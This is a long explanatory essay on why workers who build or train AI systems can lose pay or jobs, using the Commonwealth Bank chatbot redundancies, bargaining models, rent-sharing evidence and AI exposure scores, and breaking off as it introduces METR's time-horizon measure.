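# Automating oneself out of a job: why value created by workers can stop paying off when AI takes over their role

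## Why a wage pays for being needed now

Workers automate themselves out of a job when they build, train or document a system that then does the work they were paid for. Generative AI, software that learns from examples to produce text, speech or code, has brought this problem to office and professional work, because employers can train it on the records skilled people leave as they work. A wage generally pays for labour that an employer needs now. Workers keep earning from value they created last year only if the employer still needs them or they hold a separate right to the money, such as shares or a royalty.

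Kathryn Sullivan's job is a good but messy example. She worked for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia for 25 years and spent the last few writing scripts and testing responses for "Bumblebee", a chatbot that answers customers' messages. According to SBS's *Kathryn lost her banking job to a chatbot*, she expected the bank to move her to another role when that work was finished. Instead, in July 2025, the bank made her and 44 customer service colleagues redundant. Reuters reported the cuts as part of a shift towards using AI for certain tasks.

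Work like hers stays useful long after it is done. In late 2024 the Commonwealth Bank (2024) reported that its messaging platform received more than 50,000 enquiries a day and could not answer about 10 per cent of them. A script that lets the platform answer even a small share of those saves staff time every day the system runs, whether or not the person who wrote it still works there.

Then the bank reversed itself. The Finance Sector Union had taken a dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* reported that call volumes had been rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. A spokesman conceded that the 45 roles "were not redundant", according to Cyber Daily's *CBA announces ‘Australia-first’ AI plan, but has it learnt from its mistakes?* (2026). The bank offered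 the staff their jobs back or an exit payment, though Sullivan told shareholders that some of the jobs on offer were different ones. The bank's stated reason was that it had misjudged how much work there still was for these people, which had nothing to do with who had built the chatbot.

It is also unclear which system replaced whom. Finance Sector Union's *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring* tied the 45 roles to a new voice bot on the telephone line and listed online messaging jobs among further cuts, while later accounts include Sullivan among the 45 and attribute her job loss to the chatbot. The case is therefore weak evidence that Bumblebee could do her job, but better evidence for the narrower claim that helping to build a working system did not secure her job. The reversal did not end the bank's job cuts. Preston (2026), in *CBA to axe over 100 more jobs in AI push*, counted around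 300 roles in February 2026 and another 119 in April.

A starker but less well-sourced example comes from King, the Microsoft-owned maker of Candy Crush. mobilegamer.biz's *Laid off King staff set to be replaced by the AI tools* quotes anonymous staff who said that level designers had spent months building tools to make levels faster, and that copywriters had built similar tools for text. They said the company was now cutting most of the level designers and all of the copywriters. Neither King nor Microsoft had commented when the article appeared.

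### What the employer buys

Expertise is mostly in workers' heads, so a firm has to keep employing them to use it. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) describes this as renting expertise period by period. Its formal model has one firm and several workers over two periods. The first contract sets pay and employment for the first period but cannot bind either side in the second, when they bargain again.

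Real contracts also include notice periods, redundancy payments and pensions, some of which reward past service. These usually grow with salary and years worked, and none grows with the number of customers a chatbot serves. In the United States, Britain and several other countries, the law treats the employer as the first owner of what employees create as part of their jobs, including the chatbot. Once the system works, the employer can run it for years without owing its builders anything more.

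This bargain has some merit, because Sullivan was paid a salary for years when nobody could be sure the chatbot would work, and she would not have had to return any of it if the chatbot had failed. Employment is roughly an arrangement in which the employer carries the risk and keeps the gain.

A worker who knows that a project will end their job can ask for more money before starting, but one who thinks the project is just a helpful tool has no reason to. In Finance Sector Union's *CBA’s AI debacle a case study in what not to do*, Sullivan recalls being excited about a chatbot that would take over menial tasks. She and her colleagues worried about the bank moving their jobs overseas, but never imagined the software handling a whole conversation. Her pay therefore probably included nothing for giving up the role. *Why training an AI replacement can create a dilemma for workers* (Nordqvist,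 2026) describes the economists Joshua Gans and Peter Landry's model of the opposite situation, in which an employer depends on a worker's cooperation to train the system and success ends that worker's job.

### The terms of the bargain

Suppose a support engineer earns $90,000 a year and her work brings the company $120,000. Her *outside option* is what she would get without this job, usually the pay from her next best one. If that is $70,000, the other $20,000 of her salary is *worker rent*, the part of her pay above her outside option, which she loses if the job ends.

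The company also has an alternative. The *employer's fallback* is what it would earn from the position if she left, including by using AI. Suppose this starts at zero because nobody else can do the work. Her *marginal product*, the extra value the company gets from keeping her, is then the full $120,000. Any salary between $70,000 and $120,000 leaves both sides better off than parting, and they happened to settle on $90,000.

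Now she trains a system that can bring in $40,000 a year on its own, after running costs. She is as good at her job as before. But the company would have that $40,000 without her, so keeping her adds only $80,000, and it has no reason to keep paying her $90,000. Her salary can now be anywhere from $70,000 to $80,000. If the system improves until it brings in $60,000 alone, keeping her adds only $60,000, which is less than the $70,000 she can earn elsewhere. No salary then suits both sides, and the job ends even though she still produces twice as much as the system.

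That last step surprises people, I suspect because of how often the debate turns on whether AI is "as good as" a human.

 The comparison that decides the matter is between what she adds on top of the machine and what she could earn somewhere else.

Cullen and colleagues model AI in this way. In their model, a system trained on workers' know-how raises what the firm can produce with a position unfilled. The system could automate the job fully, or a low-skilled worker could use it to do the job.

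Wages also depend on present conditions in models without bargaining. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) sets the wage for each skill equal to its marginal product, given the amount of AI capital in use, and past work does not appear in the formula. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a worker's outside option sets a floor under pay, and where a firm can replace workers with machines or machines with workers, the wage equals the most the firm is willing to pay. Actual salaries adjust more slowly, because employers dislike cutting them openly and union agreements can hold them up for years. The models are therefore a better guide to where pay is heading than to what workers will earn next month.

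Building a system can still pay off for the engineer by improving her outside option, which is her next best job offer. If other companies want someone who has got a support chatbot running, that offer may rise from $70,000 to $100,000. Her past work then earns her money, but only because another employer needs her now.

### Income that does not depend on the job

A *continuing claim* is a right to income that does not depend on keeping the job. Shares are the clearest example. Commonwealth Bank's *2026 Annual Review* (2026) reports a profit of A$10,911 million for the year to June 2026 and a dividend of A$5.05 per share. Someone who held 1,000 shares through both dividend dates was due A$5,050, whether or not they had written scripts for the bank's chatbot.

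Chatbots may account for very little of that profit, since a bank earns most of its money by lending. But any money the software saves goes first to the bank and then to its shareholders. According to Commonwealth Bank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025), a chatbot named Ceba could help customers with over 200 tasks at the end of 2025. The bank does not say whether or how Ceba is related to Bumblebee.

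An inventor who licenses a patent collects fees, often for as long as the patent lasts, and an author on royalties earns a little from each copy sold, even of a book finished decades ago. Both are paid even if the payer needs no further work from them, because the manufacturer needs permission to use the invention and the publisher owes the author a share of sales. A salaried engineer may be just as inventive and a salaried copywriter may write just as well, but they normally have no such claim, because they sold their time and the employer owns the result.

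Tholen (2026) argues more broadly in *From human capital to asset ownership* that AI's effect on graduate workers depends on who captures its returns as well as on what the technology can do. That seems right, but a continuing claim can turn out to be worth nothing, since shares fall and most books sell badly. A worker who gives up salary for such a claim takes on risk that the employer used to carry.

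### How the link breaks

For workers without such a claim, pay can stop reflecting the value created when the employer dismisses a worker, keeps the worker at lower pay, or never hires the next one.

Dismissal is the one that gets news coverage and that redundancy law and most union campaigns address. It happens on a known date to a known person, so people can contest it, as the Finance Sector Union did.

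Lower pay is much harder to see than layoffs. In the model of Cullen and colleagues, workers who do not realise that their records will train an AI system share everything they know in the first period. Output may well rise in the second period, but the firm's stronger fallback pushes wages down, and the gains go to profit. Outside the model, a firm can cut real pay without announcing it by keeping raises below inflation for a few years. A union that wins a promise of no layoffs has not protected its members from this.

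When an employer stops hiring because an automated system does the work, the people who built the system may not notice. They keep their jobs and perhaps their salaries, while the company leaves vacancies unfilled or hires no juniors. The loss falls on someone who would otherwise have been hired. That person has no contract to enforce, gets no redundancy payment, and will probably never know about the lost job. Economists use *displacement* to mean the loss of a job, or of work an employer would have hired someone to do, because a machine does it. The term covers both dismissals and hires that never happen, so layoff counts miss part of it.

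### When automation raises pay

Automation does not always lower pay, and much depends on the tool. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary AI tools for aircraft maintenance. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000, and the job requires specialised training and federal certification. The first tool uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained person through an inspection. The second uses a trained mechanic's photographs, field notes and diagnostic data to recommend tests and complete the paperwork. An airline could want either, but the first would let it fill the post with almost anyone who follows directions, which weakens the trained mechanic's position. The second is of little use without the mechanic's experience, and makes that experience more productive.

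The same thing can happen to the support engineer. Suppose she brought in $120,000 before she built her system, and the two now bring in $180,000 together, while the system alone would bring in $40,000. Keeping her now adds $140,000, which is $20,000 more than before. This leaves room for a raise, but she still has to bargain for it or have another employer bid for her.

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that automation's effect on pay depends on whether it removes a job's less expert tasks or its more expert ones. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), pay rises throughout for workers whose skills complement AI, partly because firms want them both to use AI and to build more of it. Pay falls during the transition for workers whom AI can replace, and later settles at a constant fraction of national income. The first result suggests that building AI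 can pay well for as long as there is more of it to build. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, think it likely that, across the economy, AI will both dilute the value of many people's expertise and open skilled occupations to others.

Sullivan reasonably thought she was building something like the second mechanic's tool. A worker in her position today would have to work out whether that was true.

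A worker whose role AI may take over has to make several judgements, which build on one another: what their pay depends on, how much of the job AI can do, whether automating that part raises or lowers pay for the rest, what the employment data show for similar workers, and what they would lose with the role. To negotiate, they then need to work out how their know-how passes to the employer, whether to help train the replacement and on what terms, and which continuing claims are worth asking for.

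## Working out what a particular wage rests on

The support engineer's salary could settle anywhere between what she could earn elsewhere and what she added to her company. A standard bargaining formula picks out one point in that range:

w = o + b(v − f − o)

The wage is w, and the worker's outside option is o. The employer earns v from the position while she fills it, before paying her, and f is the employer's fallback if she leaves. The amount in brackets is the surplus, which is what the two sides gain by staying together, and b is the fraction of it that goes to her. Her marginal product is v − f. The engineer's original $90,000 fits the formula when b is 0.4.

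Suppose an analyst at an insurance company could earn $80,000 a year elsewhere, brings in $200,000, and gets 40% of the surplus. While the company has no fallback, the surplus is $120,000 and her wage is $128,000, which is the $80,000 she could earn elsewhere plus her $48,000 share. If the company then acquires an AI system that could bring in $90,000 without her, the surplus shrinks to $30,000 and her wage to $92,000. If the system could bring in $130,000 without her, no surplus is left and the job ends.

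| Employer's fallback (f) | Value with her in the job (v) | Marginal product (v − f) | Wage (w) | Worker rent (w − o) | Left for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 128 | 48 | 72 |
| 90 | 200 | 110 | 92 | 12 | 108 |
| 130 | 200 | 70 | job ends | 0 | 130 |

Her value in the job never fell. She could bring in 200 in every row, and between the first row and the second, 36 of her pay simply moves to the company. If the system learned from her own case files, her good work last year is part of the reason for her pay cut this year. (Her pay could still rise if the system also raised v, as in the support engineer's case.)

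The threat of automation can lower wages even if the company never switches the system on. In Leduc and Liu's (2024) model of the business cycle, the threat alone weakens workers' bargaining power and holds wages down. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, looked for the same effect in American survey data, using an index of how easily machines could do each job. Where the threat was greater, wages were lower even without adoption, and experience in the occupation raised pay less. The index may also reflect other things that make a job badly paid, so this evidence is only suggestive.

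A worker can estimate some of these numbers. A real job offer is better evidence of her outside option than a salary survey. To estimate the fallback, she might look at whether colleagues and software got through her work the last time she was away for a month, or whether it was left until she returned. The fraction b is harder to observe, though past raises in good years give a hint. If b is 0.4, an extra 10 on her outside option raises her wage by 6, while an extra 10 of value to the employer raises it by only 4, so getting a better offer can raise her pay more than improving her work by the same amount.

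### When pay cannot fall

The formula assumes that the wage can move. If a union agreement instead fixes the analyst's pay at 128, the company makes 72 by keeping her, and it will replace her as soon as the system can bring in more than 72 alone. At a fallback of 90, she would keep her job at a wage of 92 if her pay were flexible, but she loses it if her pay is fixed. This is awkward for a negotiator, because the clause that protects her salary also makes replacing her worthwhile sooner.

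Her departure is also wasteful, because the 80 she would earn elsewhere and the 90 the system would bring in total 170, less than the 200 she was producing. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, studied this problem in the United States between 1980 and 2016. In their model, firms automate high-rent work first, because the rent makes those workers cost the firm more than they cost the economy. They estimate that automation pushed workers out of jobs paying about 35 per cent more than those workers' time was worth elsewhere, and that the waste offset 60 to 90 per cent of automation's productivity gains.

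All of this happened before generative AI, but one of their methods is still useful. They used quit rates as a sign of rent, because people seldom leave a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere. If hardly anyone resigns from a department, its pay probably contains a good deal of rent.

Workers can also lose when their pay is fixed. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans 2026) considers people who care about the difference their own work makes. A machine that could do the task reduces that difference even if nobody uses it. Where existing contracts set the wage, the people already in the job bear this loss, up to the size of their rent.

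### When employers compete

In a fully competitive labour market, many employers could use the analyst equally well and she could move between them at no cost. They would bid for her until her outside option equalled her marginal product, leaving no surplus to divide and no rent, so b would not matter. Losing a particular job would cost her very little, since the next one would pay the same.

Competition also protects the analyst against her own employer's AI system, as long as other insurers do not have it. They will still pay for her work, so her employer cannot cut her wage far without losing her. That protection disappears once every insurer can buy the same system. In the competitive model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, workers who are perfect substitutes for AI earn the price of the AI, so cheaper AI lowers their pay at every employer. The analyst's outside option in the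 bargaining formula also falls. If it drops from 80 to 60 while the fallback stays at 90, her wage falls from 92 to 80.

Wages therefore depend on which rival employers survive. In an example from *Organizing Intelligence*, large AI firms undercut the companies that employ people and drive them out of business, and wages fall to the outside option. Even a small employer can sustain a wage premium, so its closure can reduce pay more than its size suggests. A specialist with twenty possible employers is fairly close to the competitive case, while someone whose expertise is in one company's internal systems is far from it, however skilled they are.

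### Pay that buys effort

Employers sometimes pay above the market rate because managers cannot easily see how carefully someone works. A worker who would hate to lose a well-paid job has a reason to take care. A bonus for good results also gives them a reason to take care.

*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models how AI can remove this kind of rent. In the model, a worker chooses between high effort, which always produces a good result, and low effort, which produces one with probability q. The employer sees only the result and cannot fine the worker for a bad one. To make high effort worthwhile for the worker, the payment for a good result must be at least the extra cost of high effort divided by 1 − q.

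Suppose high effort is as bad for the worker as losing 40 (in thousands, as before), low effort is as bad as losing 10, and low effort still succeeds three times in four. The employer must pay 30 ÷ 0.25 = 120 to get high effort. The worker's next best job is worth 60 after allowing for the effort it takes, so 100 would be enough to fill the post, and the other 20 is rent. A good result is worth 220 to the employer, which leaves a profit of 100. If the employer instead offered a flat wage of 70 and accepted low effort, it would make 95 on average, so it slightly prefers to offer the better job.

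Now AI cuts the cost of high effort to 38 and the cost of low effort to 2, because a chatbot can produce a passable draft in minutes. Low effort is now much more tempting, so the employer would have to pay 144 to get high effort, which would leave it only 76. A flat wage of 62 buys low effort and leaves the employer 103. The employer therefore redesigns the job around passable work, and pay falls from 120 to 62. Part of that drop reflects easier work, but the worker is still 20 worse off, while the employer gains just 3.

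No machine took over the worker's tasks in this example, so a measure of how many tasks AI can do would not show the change. The result depends on AI helping with mediocre work more than with careful work, which Fahn and colleagues infer from studies where the weakest performers gained most. A tool that mainly made careful checking easier would favour the better job, though with a smaller bonus. A strong outside option also favours the better job. If the worker's next best job were worth 90, the flat wage would have to be 92, and the employer would do better to keep paying for high effort.

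### Pay that arrives late

The economist Edward Lazear argued in the 1970s that employers may pay workers less than their marginal product when they are young and more when they are older. The later pay works like a deposit that workers lose, along with their jobs, if they are caught slacking. Burkhauser and Quinn, discussing this argument, point out that when a contract covers many years, the wage need not match marginal product in each year, even in a competitive market.

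Suppose a worker adds 100 a year in value for twenty years and earns 85 in each of the first ten years and 115 in each of the last ten. Ignoring interest, her total pay equals the value she adds. If the job ends after year ten, she has earned 150 less than she added. The employer saves a net 15 a year by letting her go at that point, whether or not it has any AI.

*Severance Pay, Pensions, and Efficient Mobility* (Lazear, 1982) reports that employers offered more valuable pensions to people who retired early. An employer is unlikely to pay someone to leave unless that person costs more than they add. This evidence is more than forty years old and pensions have changed a lot since, but a voluntary buyout offer is still some evidence that the employer thinks a worker costs more than they add.

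Deferred pay is the main case in which a salary pays for past work. The worker's claim to it is fragile, because usually nobody has written it down and the worker can collect it only by staying. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, notes that such arrangements would break down if employers dismissed people early to avoid the years of higher pay, and argues that age discrimination law helps to prevent this. The law may be less help against automation, since an employer that closes a whole department can often give a reason unrelated to age. A worker whose pay has climbed steeply with seniority while the work stayed much the same has good reason to suspect that some of it is deferred, and to ask for severance terms in writing.

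### How much of the employer's gain reaches pay

Economists call it *rent sharing* when an employer passes part of an extra profit on to its workers as higher pay. Some of the best evidence comes from patents, because a patent gives a company a valuable monopoly at a known date. In *Who Profits from Patents?*, Kline, Petkova and colleagues used American tax records to compare companies whose first patent application was initially approved with similar companies whose first application was initially rejected. The companies were small, with a median of 17 workers.

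Approval of a patent application that was likely to be valuable raised the company's surplus, roughly its profits plus its pay, by about $12,400 per employee a year. Average pay rose by about $3,700, or 30 cents of each extra dollar of surplus. Employees who had been at the company since the year of the application got about 61 cents. Among those who had never been named as an inventor on a patent application, the figure was still 48 cents.

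New recruits got no detectable increase in starting pay, although the simple formula would give them a share of the higher surplus too. Kline and colleagues explain the difference between recruits and established workers by how hard each group is to replace. They estimate that replacing an established worker at one of these companies cost about as much as a new recruit's annual earnings, and that established workers captured roughly 73 per cent of their replacement cost as extra pay. In the formula, established workers had a low f. The gains were also concentrated among men and the better paid, so many workers got little despite the average gain.

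The evidence on AI is less encouraging. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, including software developers, accountants and customer support staff. It linked their answers to official pay records and compared how the earnings of chatbot users and non-users changed from before ChatGPT's release until December 2024.

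Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbot use on earnings and could rule out an average change of more than 2 per cent in either direction. The result was the same for daily users and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. Users did earn about 4 per cent more than similar non-users, and about 9 per cent more if their employer encouraged chatbot use, but those gaps were there before ChatGPT existed, and the estimate allows for them. In all, 97.7 per cent of users said chatbots had not affected their pay.

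This is odd if labour markets are competitive, because workers who make themselves more productive should be able to get paid for it. Rigid wages do not seem to explain it, since most of these workers negotiate pay every year and individual earnings changed a lot. Perhaps people overestimated the time they saved, or liked the easier work enough not to ask for more money. Most users also said they spent the saved time on other tasks at the same job, where the employer benefits first.

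The study found no fall in pay either, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut total hours. So in 2024, chatbots had apparently not given Danish employers a fallback good enough to push wages down. The data stop before AI agents that can carry out long tasks by themselves came into wide use, so I would not use them to forecast. Users who had changed occupation were an exception, with earnings that grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, although they may well have been advancing in their careers already.

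In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) asked 1,736 German tax advisory firms what they planned to do with the gains from automation. They showed a random selection of the firms expert estimates of how much of the work computers could already do. The estimates were 100 per cent for tax clerks and 62 per cent for qualified tax advisers, and nearly every firm had guessed lower.

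Firms that saw the estimates raised their forecasts of revenue growth by 1.6 percentage points and profit growth by 2.6 points, but wage growth by only 0.3 points. Their hiring and firing plans did not change. Workers should have been in a strong position, since the trade had more than three vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk.

The forecast rises of 0.3% in wages and 2.6% in profit apply to different sums, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the staff's share of the gain. In a firm with a wage bill of €500,000 and a profit of €250,000, staff would get €1,500 and the owners €6,500. The staff's share would be nearly a fifth, which is still small. German law fixes the fees for many tax services, so a firm that works faster can serve more clients without lowering its prices. Where firms can set their own prices, competition might pass much of the gain to customers instead of owners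 and staff.

A patent raises what a company and its staff produce together but leaves what the company could produce without them roughly unchanged. An AI system can raise both, so workers will probably get a smaller share of the gains from it than they would from a patent.

### A smaller share of a larger total

Even so, automation need not lower wages across the economy. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, start from the identity that the average wage equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share of output. If output per worker is 100 and labour gets 65 per cent, the average wage is 65. If automation raises output per worker to 120 and cuts labour's share to 60 per cent, the average wage still rises to 72.

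Whether this happens depends on how much output rises as the labour share falls. Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When the share is above that level, a fall in it raises wages. They estimate that the share was above that level in all 12 of the industrialised countries they examined, and that its decline in the United States accounted for about 16 per cent of real wage growth there between 1954 and 2019.

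The argument depends on competition among companies. If labour's share falls because companies have gained market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too. The estimates also come from decades in which machines mostly did other kinds of work, and AI may not follow the same curve.

For someone judging a particular job, the bigger limitation is that the theory describes the average wage. Autor and Kausik acknowledge that wages in some sectors may fall while the average rises. A richer economy helps the insurance analyst mainly by improving her outside option, and only if she can get one of the jobs whose pay has gone up. If that option improves from 80 to 90 and the company's fallback is also 90, her wage under the formula rises from 92 to 98, still well below the 128 she started on.

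### Past credit and average output

If a system will keep saving a company two million dollars a year after its builder leaves, that saving is part of the employer's fallback. People often list what they have built in pay negotiations, but mentioning such a system may even remind the employer how little it now depends on the person who built it. In the patent study, workers who left the successful companies saw much smaller earnings gains than those who stayed, and Kline and colleagues could not distinguish the leavers' gains from zero.

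Past work still helps a worker's wage if it leads to an offer from another employer, or if nobody else knows how to repair the system. Some employers also reward past achievements out of fairness or to encourage other staff, but a worker cannot rely on this.

The other common mistake is to confuse average output with marginal product. Suppose the insurance company has ten analysts who together bring in 2,000, an average of 200 each. One of them resigns, the other nine and the AI system take over most of her cases, and the total drops to 1,930, so her marginal product was 70. The average of 200 has almost no bearing on what the company would pay to keep any one analyst.

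The calculation changes if all ten analysts leave at once, because nobody would be left to absorb their work and the system alone might bring in only 900. Together the analysts add 1,100, or 110 each, which is well above the 80 each could earn elsewhere. The company may therefore have good reason to pay all ten to stay, even if it would be willing to lose any one of them. This is a fairly strong argument for bargaining as a group.

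## Judging how much of a skilled job AI can do

The insurance analyst's wage fell from 128 to 92 because her employer acquired a system that could do much of her work without her. To anticipate such a fall, a worker needs to know how much of the job AI can do. Most published estimates are *exposure* scores, which measure how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or how much of it people already do with AI. Newspapers rank jobs by these scores, and official reports use them to describe who is at risk. A high score does not by itself predict job loss, and two scores for the same occupation can differ widely.

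### How exposure scores work

Most scores start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in about 900 occupations. The tasks for massage therapists, for example, include developing treatment plans and keeping records. Researchers rate how well AI could do each task, or match the task to records of real AI use. They then average the ratings for each occupation, often giving some tasks more weight.

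The most widely used scores come from "GPTs are GPTs", a 2023 study led by OpenAI staff. People and GPT-4 judged whether a language model would at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, *AI Exposure Scores*, 2026). A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could save that much time, 0.5 if it would also need extra software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average of its task scores, so an occupation with four equally weighted tasks scoring 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has an exposure of 0.5. The study estimated that 80 per cent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent had at least half.

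This reversed an older view of automation. In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replaced people in routine tasks and helped them with analysis and dealing with other people. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, in *The Future of Employment* (2017), rated whole occupations and put 47 per cent of American employment at high risk of automation, mostly in lower-paid work. Michael Webb's 2019 paper compared the wording of AI patents with task descriptions and found that AI, unlike earlier software and robots, was aimed mainly at highly skilled work. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, calculate that the 2023 scores likewise give the best-paid fifth of American workers a higher average exposure than the worst-paid fifth, 0.50 against 0.18.

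Scores based on real use have a different weakness, since they can miss tasks that AI is able to do. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, matches conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. Only 7.6 per cent of the tasks in the audit by Mouchel and colleagues had enough recorded use to count. The rest include many that AI cannot do, but also some that people do with another company's product or have not yet thought of giving to AI.

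### Why the scores disagree

Mouchel and colleagues tested how much the 2023 scores depend on their builders' choices by having seven openly available AI models rate every task again, using recent news and research on AI. Six of the seven rated more tasks than GPT-4 had as ones a chatbot alone could speed up. The ratings differed most for tasks that would also need new software, a connection to company systems or image understanding. GPT-4 had put 41 per cent of tasks in that group, while the new models put only 12 to 24 per cent there.

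"GPTs are GPTs" gives half credit to tasks that depend on software nobody has built yet, which puts 36.2 million American workers in occupations that score above 0.5. The number drops to 5.5 million with no credit and rises to 74.1 million with full credit. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no further evidence about AI could settle the right weight, because it is a choice about how much to count unbuilt software. For a single worker the question is more factual, and she can often find out whether her employer is connecting an AI system to its claims database.

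Some occupations' scores change a lot. Court reporters fall from 0.96 under the 2023 scores to 0.21 under one version of the new ones, and paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86. The new scores are not necessarily better, because the project used fairly small models to estimate what much stronger systems could do, and nobody outside the project checked the ratings.

Using stronger models for the rating does not remove the problem. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Yin and colleagues, who gave the 2023 instructions to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold among the three models. Their ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work, where judgement and relationships matter a lot. Lund and colleagues also cite Frank and colleagues' finding that scores from different studies agree only weakly, and that some rank occupations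 in roughly opposite orders.

Another choice is whether to count tasks or hours. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long workers spend on each O\*NET task, using official data on how often they do it and a language model's judgements about which tasks take longer. For massage therapists, 44 per cent of tasks are exposed to AI but only 16 per cent of working time, because exposed work such as treatment plans and records takes up little of the day. For actuaries, the figures are 37 per cent of tasks and 89 per cent of time, because they spend most of their hours on a few exposed tasks such as analysing statistics and calculating premiums.

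Weighting tasks by the hours they take replaces 11 of the 25 occupations ranked as most exposed. Nine of the 11 that drop out are clerical or customer service jobs, and the new entries include actuaries, economists, statisticians and computer programmers. The time estimates are rough, though workers in five occupations ranked their tasks by length in an order that broadly matched the estimates.

An official comparing hundreds of occupations has few alternatives to such scores, but can at least check whether a conclusion holds under a different weighting. A worker or union negotiator needs more direct evidence about the particular job.

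### Assessing a single job

A worker knows details of her own week that no national database contains. She can start by listing her tasks and the hours each one takes, preferably from a calendar or timesheet covering a normal month. People tend to remember the work they consider their real job and forget the hours they spend chasing colleagues for information. Those hours belong on the list even if they aren't in any job description.

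For each task, she can then try a current AI system on a few pieces of work she finished recently, so she knows what a good result looks like. The useful measure is the share of her time it would save, after subtracting the time she spends writing instructions and correcting mistakes. The order of the tasks also matters. Demirer and colleagues, whose model Lund and colleagues summarise, treat a job as a chain of steps in which AI takes over runs of neighbouring steps. A step that AI does well may save little time if a person has to prepare its input and then work from its output.

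The saving also depends on how much work it takes to check the result. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) separates producing a first version from judging whether it is right, and shows how checking can become the bottleneck. Suppose software can check a fifth of a department's output, and staff have time to check half of the rest. Then 60 per cent of the output is checked, 20 per cent by software and 40 per cent by staff. If AI doubles the output and the number of staff stays the same, they can check only a quarter of the rest, and the checked share falls to 40 per cent. If software can check everything, the checked share doesn't fall as output grows.

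Automated tests can check an unusually large share of programming work within minutes, whereas a mistake in a pension calculation or a building's drainage may take years to show. Where checking takes as long as doing the work, AI saves very little unless the employer skips the checks. Some employers will, so it helps for a worker to consider what her employer would do as well as what it should do.

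She should also ask who answers for mistakes. In many jobs, a licensed person must sign the work, or a client expects someone to blame. Gan assumes that people will always do some of the checking for this reason. That seems plausible for now, but one engineer can sign for drawings that used to take ten engineers to produce, so a rule requiring a human signature may protect only one of those ten jobs.

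Finally, some knowledge is not written down anywhere. A good test is to imagine a competent stranger who has read every document in the company, and ask what they would still get wrong in their first month. They might not know that one customer always asks for less than it needs, or that a particular report is unreliable at the end of each quarter. An AI system without this knowledge will make the same mistakes. The paper that introduced the 2023 scores acknowledges that lists of tasks may leave out such skills. Unwritten knowledge protects the worker only until the employer finds a way to record it.

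### An engineer's 40-hour week

Here is how the procedure might turn out for a hypothetical software engineer. "Removable" means the share of the hours she would no longer need to work, after allowing for time spent instructing the AI system.

| Task | Hours | Removable | Hours removed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 14 | 90% | 12.6 | Automated tests catch most errors |
| Review and testing | 8 | 50% | 4.0 | AI finds many faults, but someone must decide which matter |
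| Debugging | 6 | 50% | 3.0 | Rare faults depend on knowing the system's history |
| Settling requirements | 8 | 10% | 0.8 | Customers disagree, and much of what they want is unwritten |
| Responsibility for failures | 4 | 0% | 0.0 | The company wants a named person to answer for them |
| **Total** | **40** | **51%** | **20.4** | |

The same judgements can produce quite different overall figures. The unweighted average of the five percentages is 40 per cent. "GPTs are GPTs" would count coding, review and debugging as fully exposed if a chatbot alone could halve the time they take. Those tasks fill 28 of her 40 hours, so her week would count as 70 per cent exposed, even though AI saves only 51 per cent of it.

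The total also depends heavily on the guesses behind it. If AI leads her team to produce much more code and she has to spend five extra hours a week reviewing it, the saving drops to 15.4 hours, or a little under 39 per cent. A range such as 35 to 55 per cent would reflect this uncertainty better than a single figure of 51 per cent.

The 51 per cent figure measures the share of her hours that AI could save, not her chance of dismissal. What happens to her depends on what the company does with the saved hours. Suppose it employs ten such engineers. Their present output would take 196 hours a week instead of 400, which is just under five full-time jobs. If the company wants no more software than before, it needs only about half of the engineers. If it wants 50 per cent more because software has become cheaper, it needs a little over seven, and if it wants twice as much, it needs nearly all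 ten. Her own risk also depends on how the company chooses whom to dismiss, which is seldom at random.

An engineer who works alone at a small company is in a different position, because even if AI takes over 51 per cent of her work, somebody still has to do the remaining 19.6 hours. The company might cut her to part time, give her other work or pass her remaining tasks to a colleague.

The 51 per cent also does not measure the employer's fallback. A system that can write code but cannot find out what the customers want may bring in almost nothing on its own, however many of her hours it saves. Her position could then change suddenly, because AI that learned the last few tasks might raise the fallback more than all the earlier improvements combined. Until then, her pay depends partly on what the remaining 19.6 hours are worth to the company.

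### The staff of AI companies

Companies that develop AI are probably the furthest along in automating their own skilled jobs. They have the strongest systems, employees who know how to use them, and a commercial reason to try. Other software teams may later see similar changes, but these companies' experience is weaker evidence about jobs whose results are harder to check.

The best-known measure of what AI can do in this kind of work is the *time horizon*, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need. METR times experts on a large set of mostly software tasks, has the model attempt them, and fits a curve to find the task length at which the model's chance of success falls to 50 per cent.

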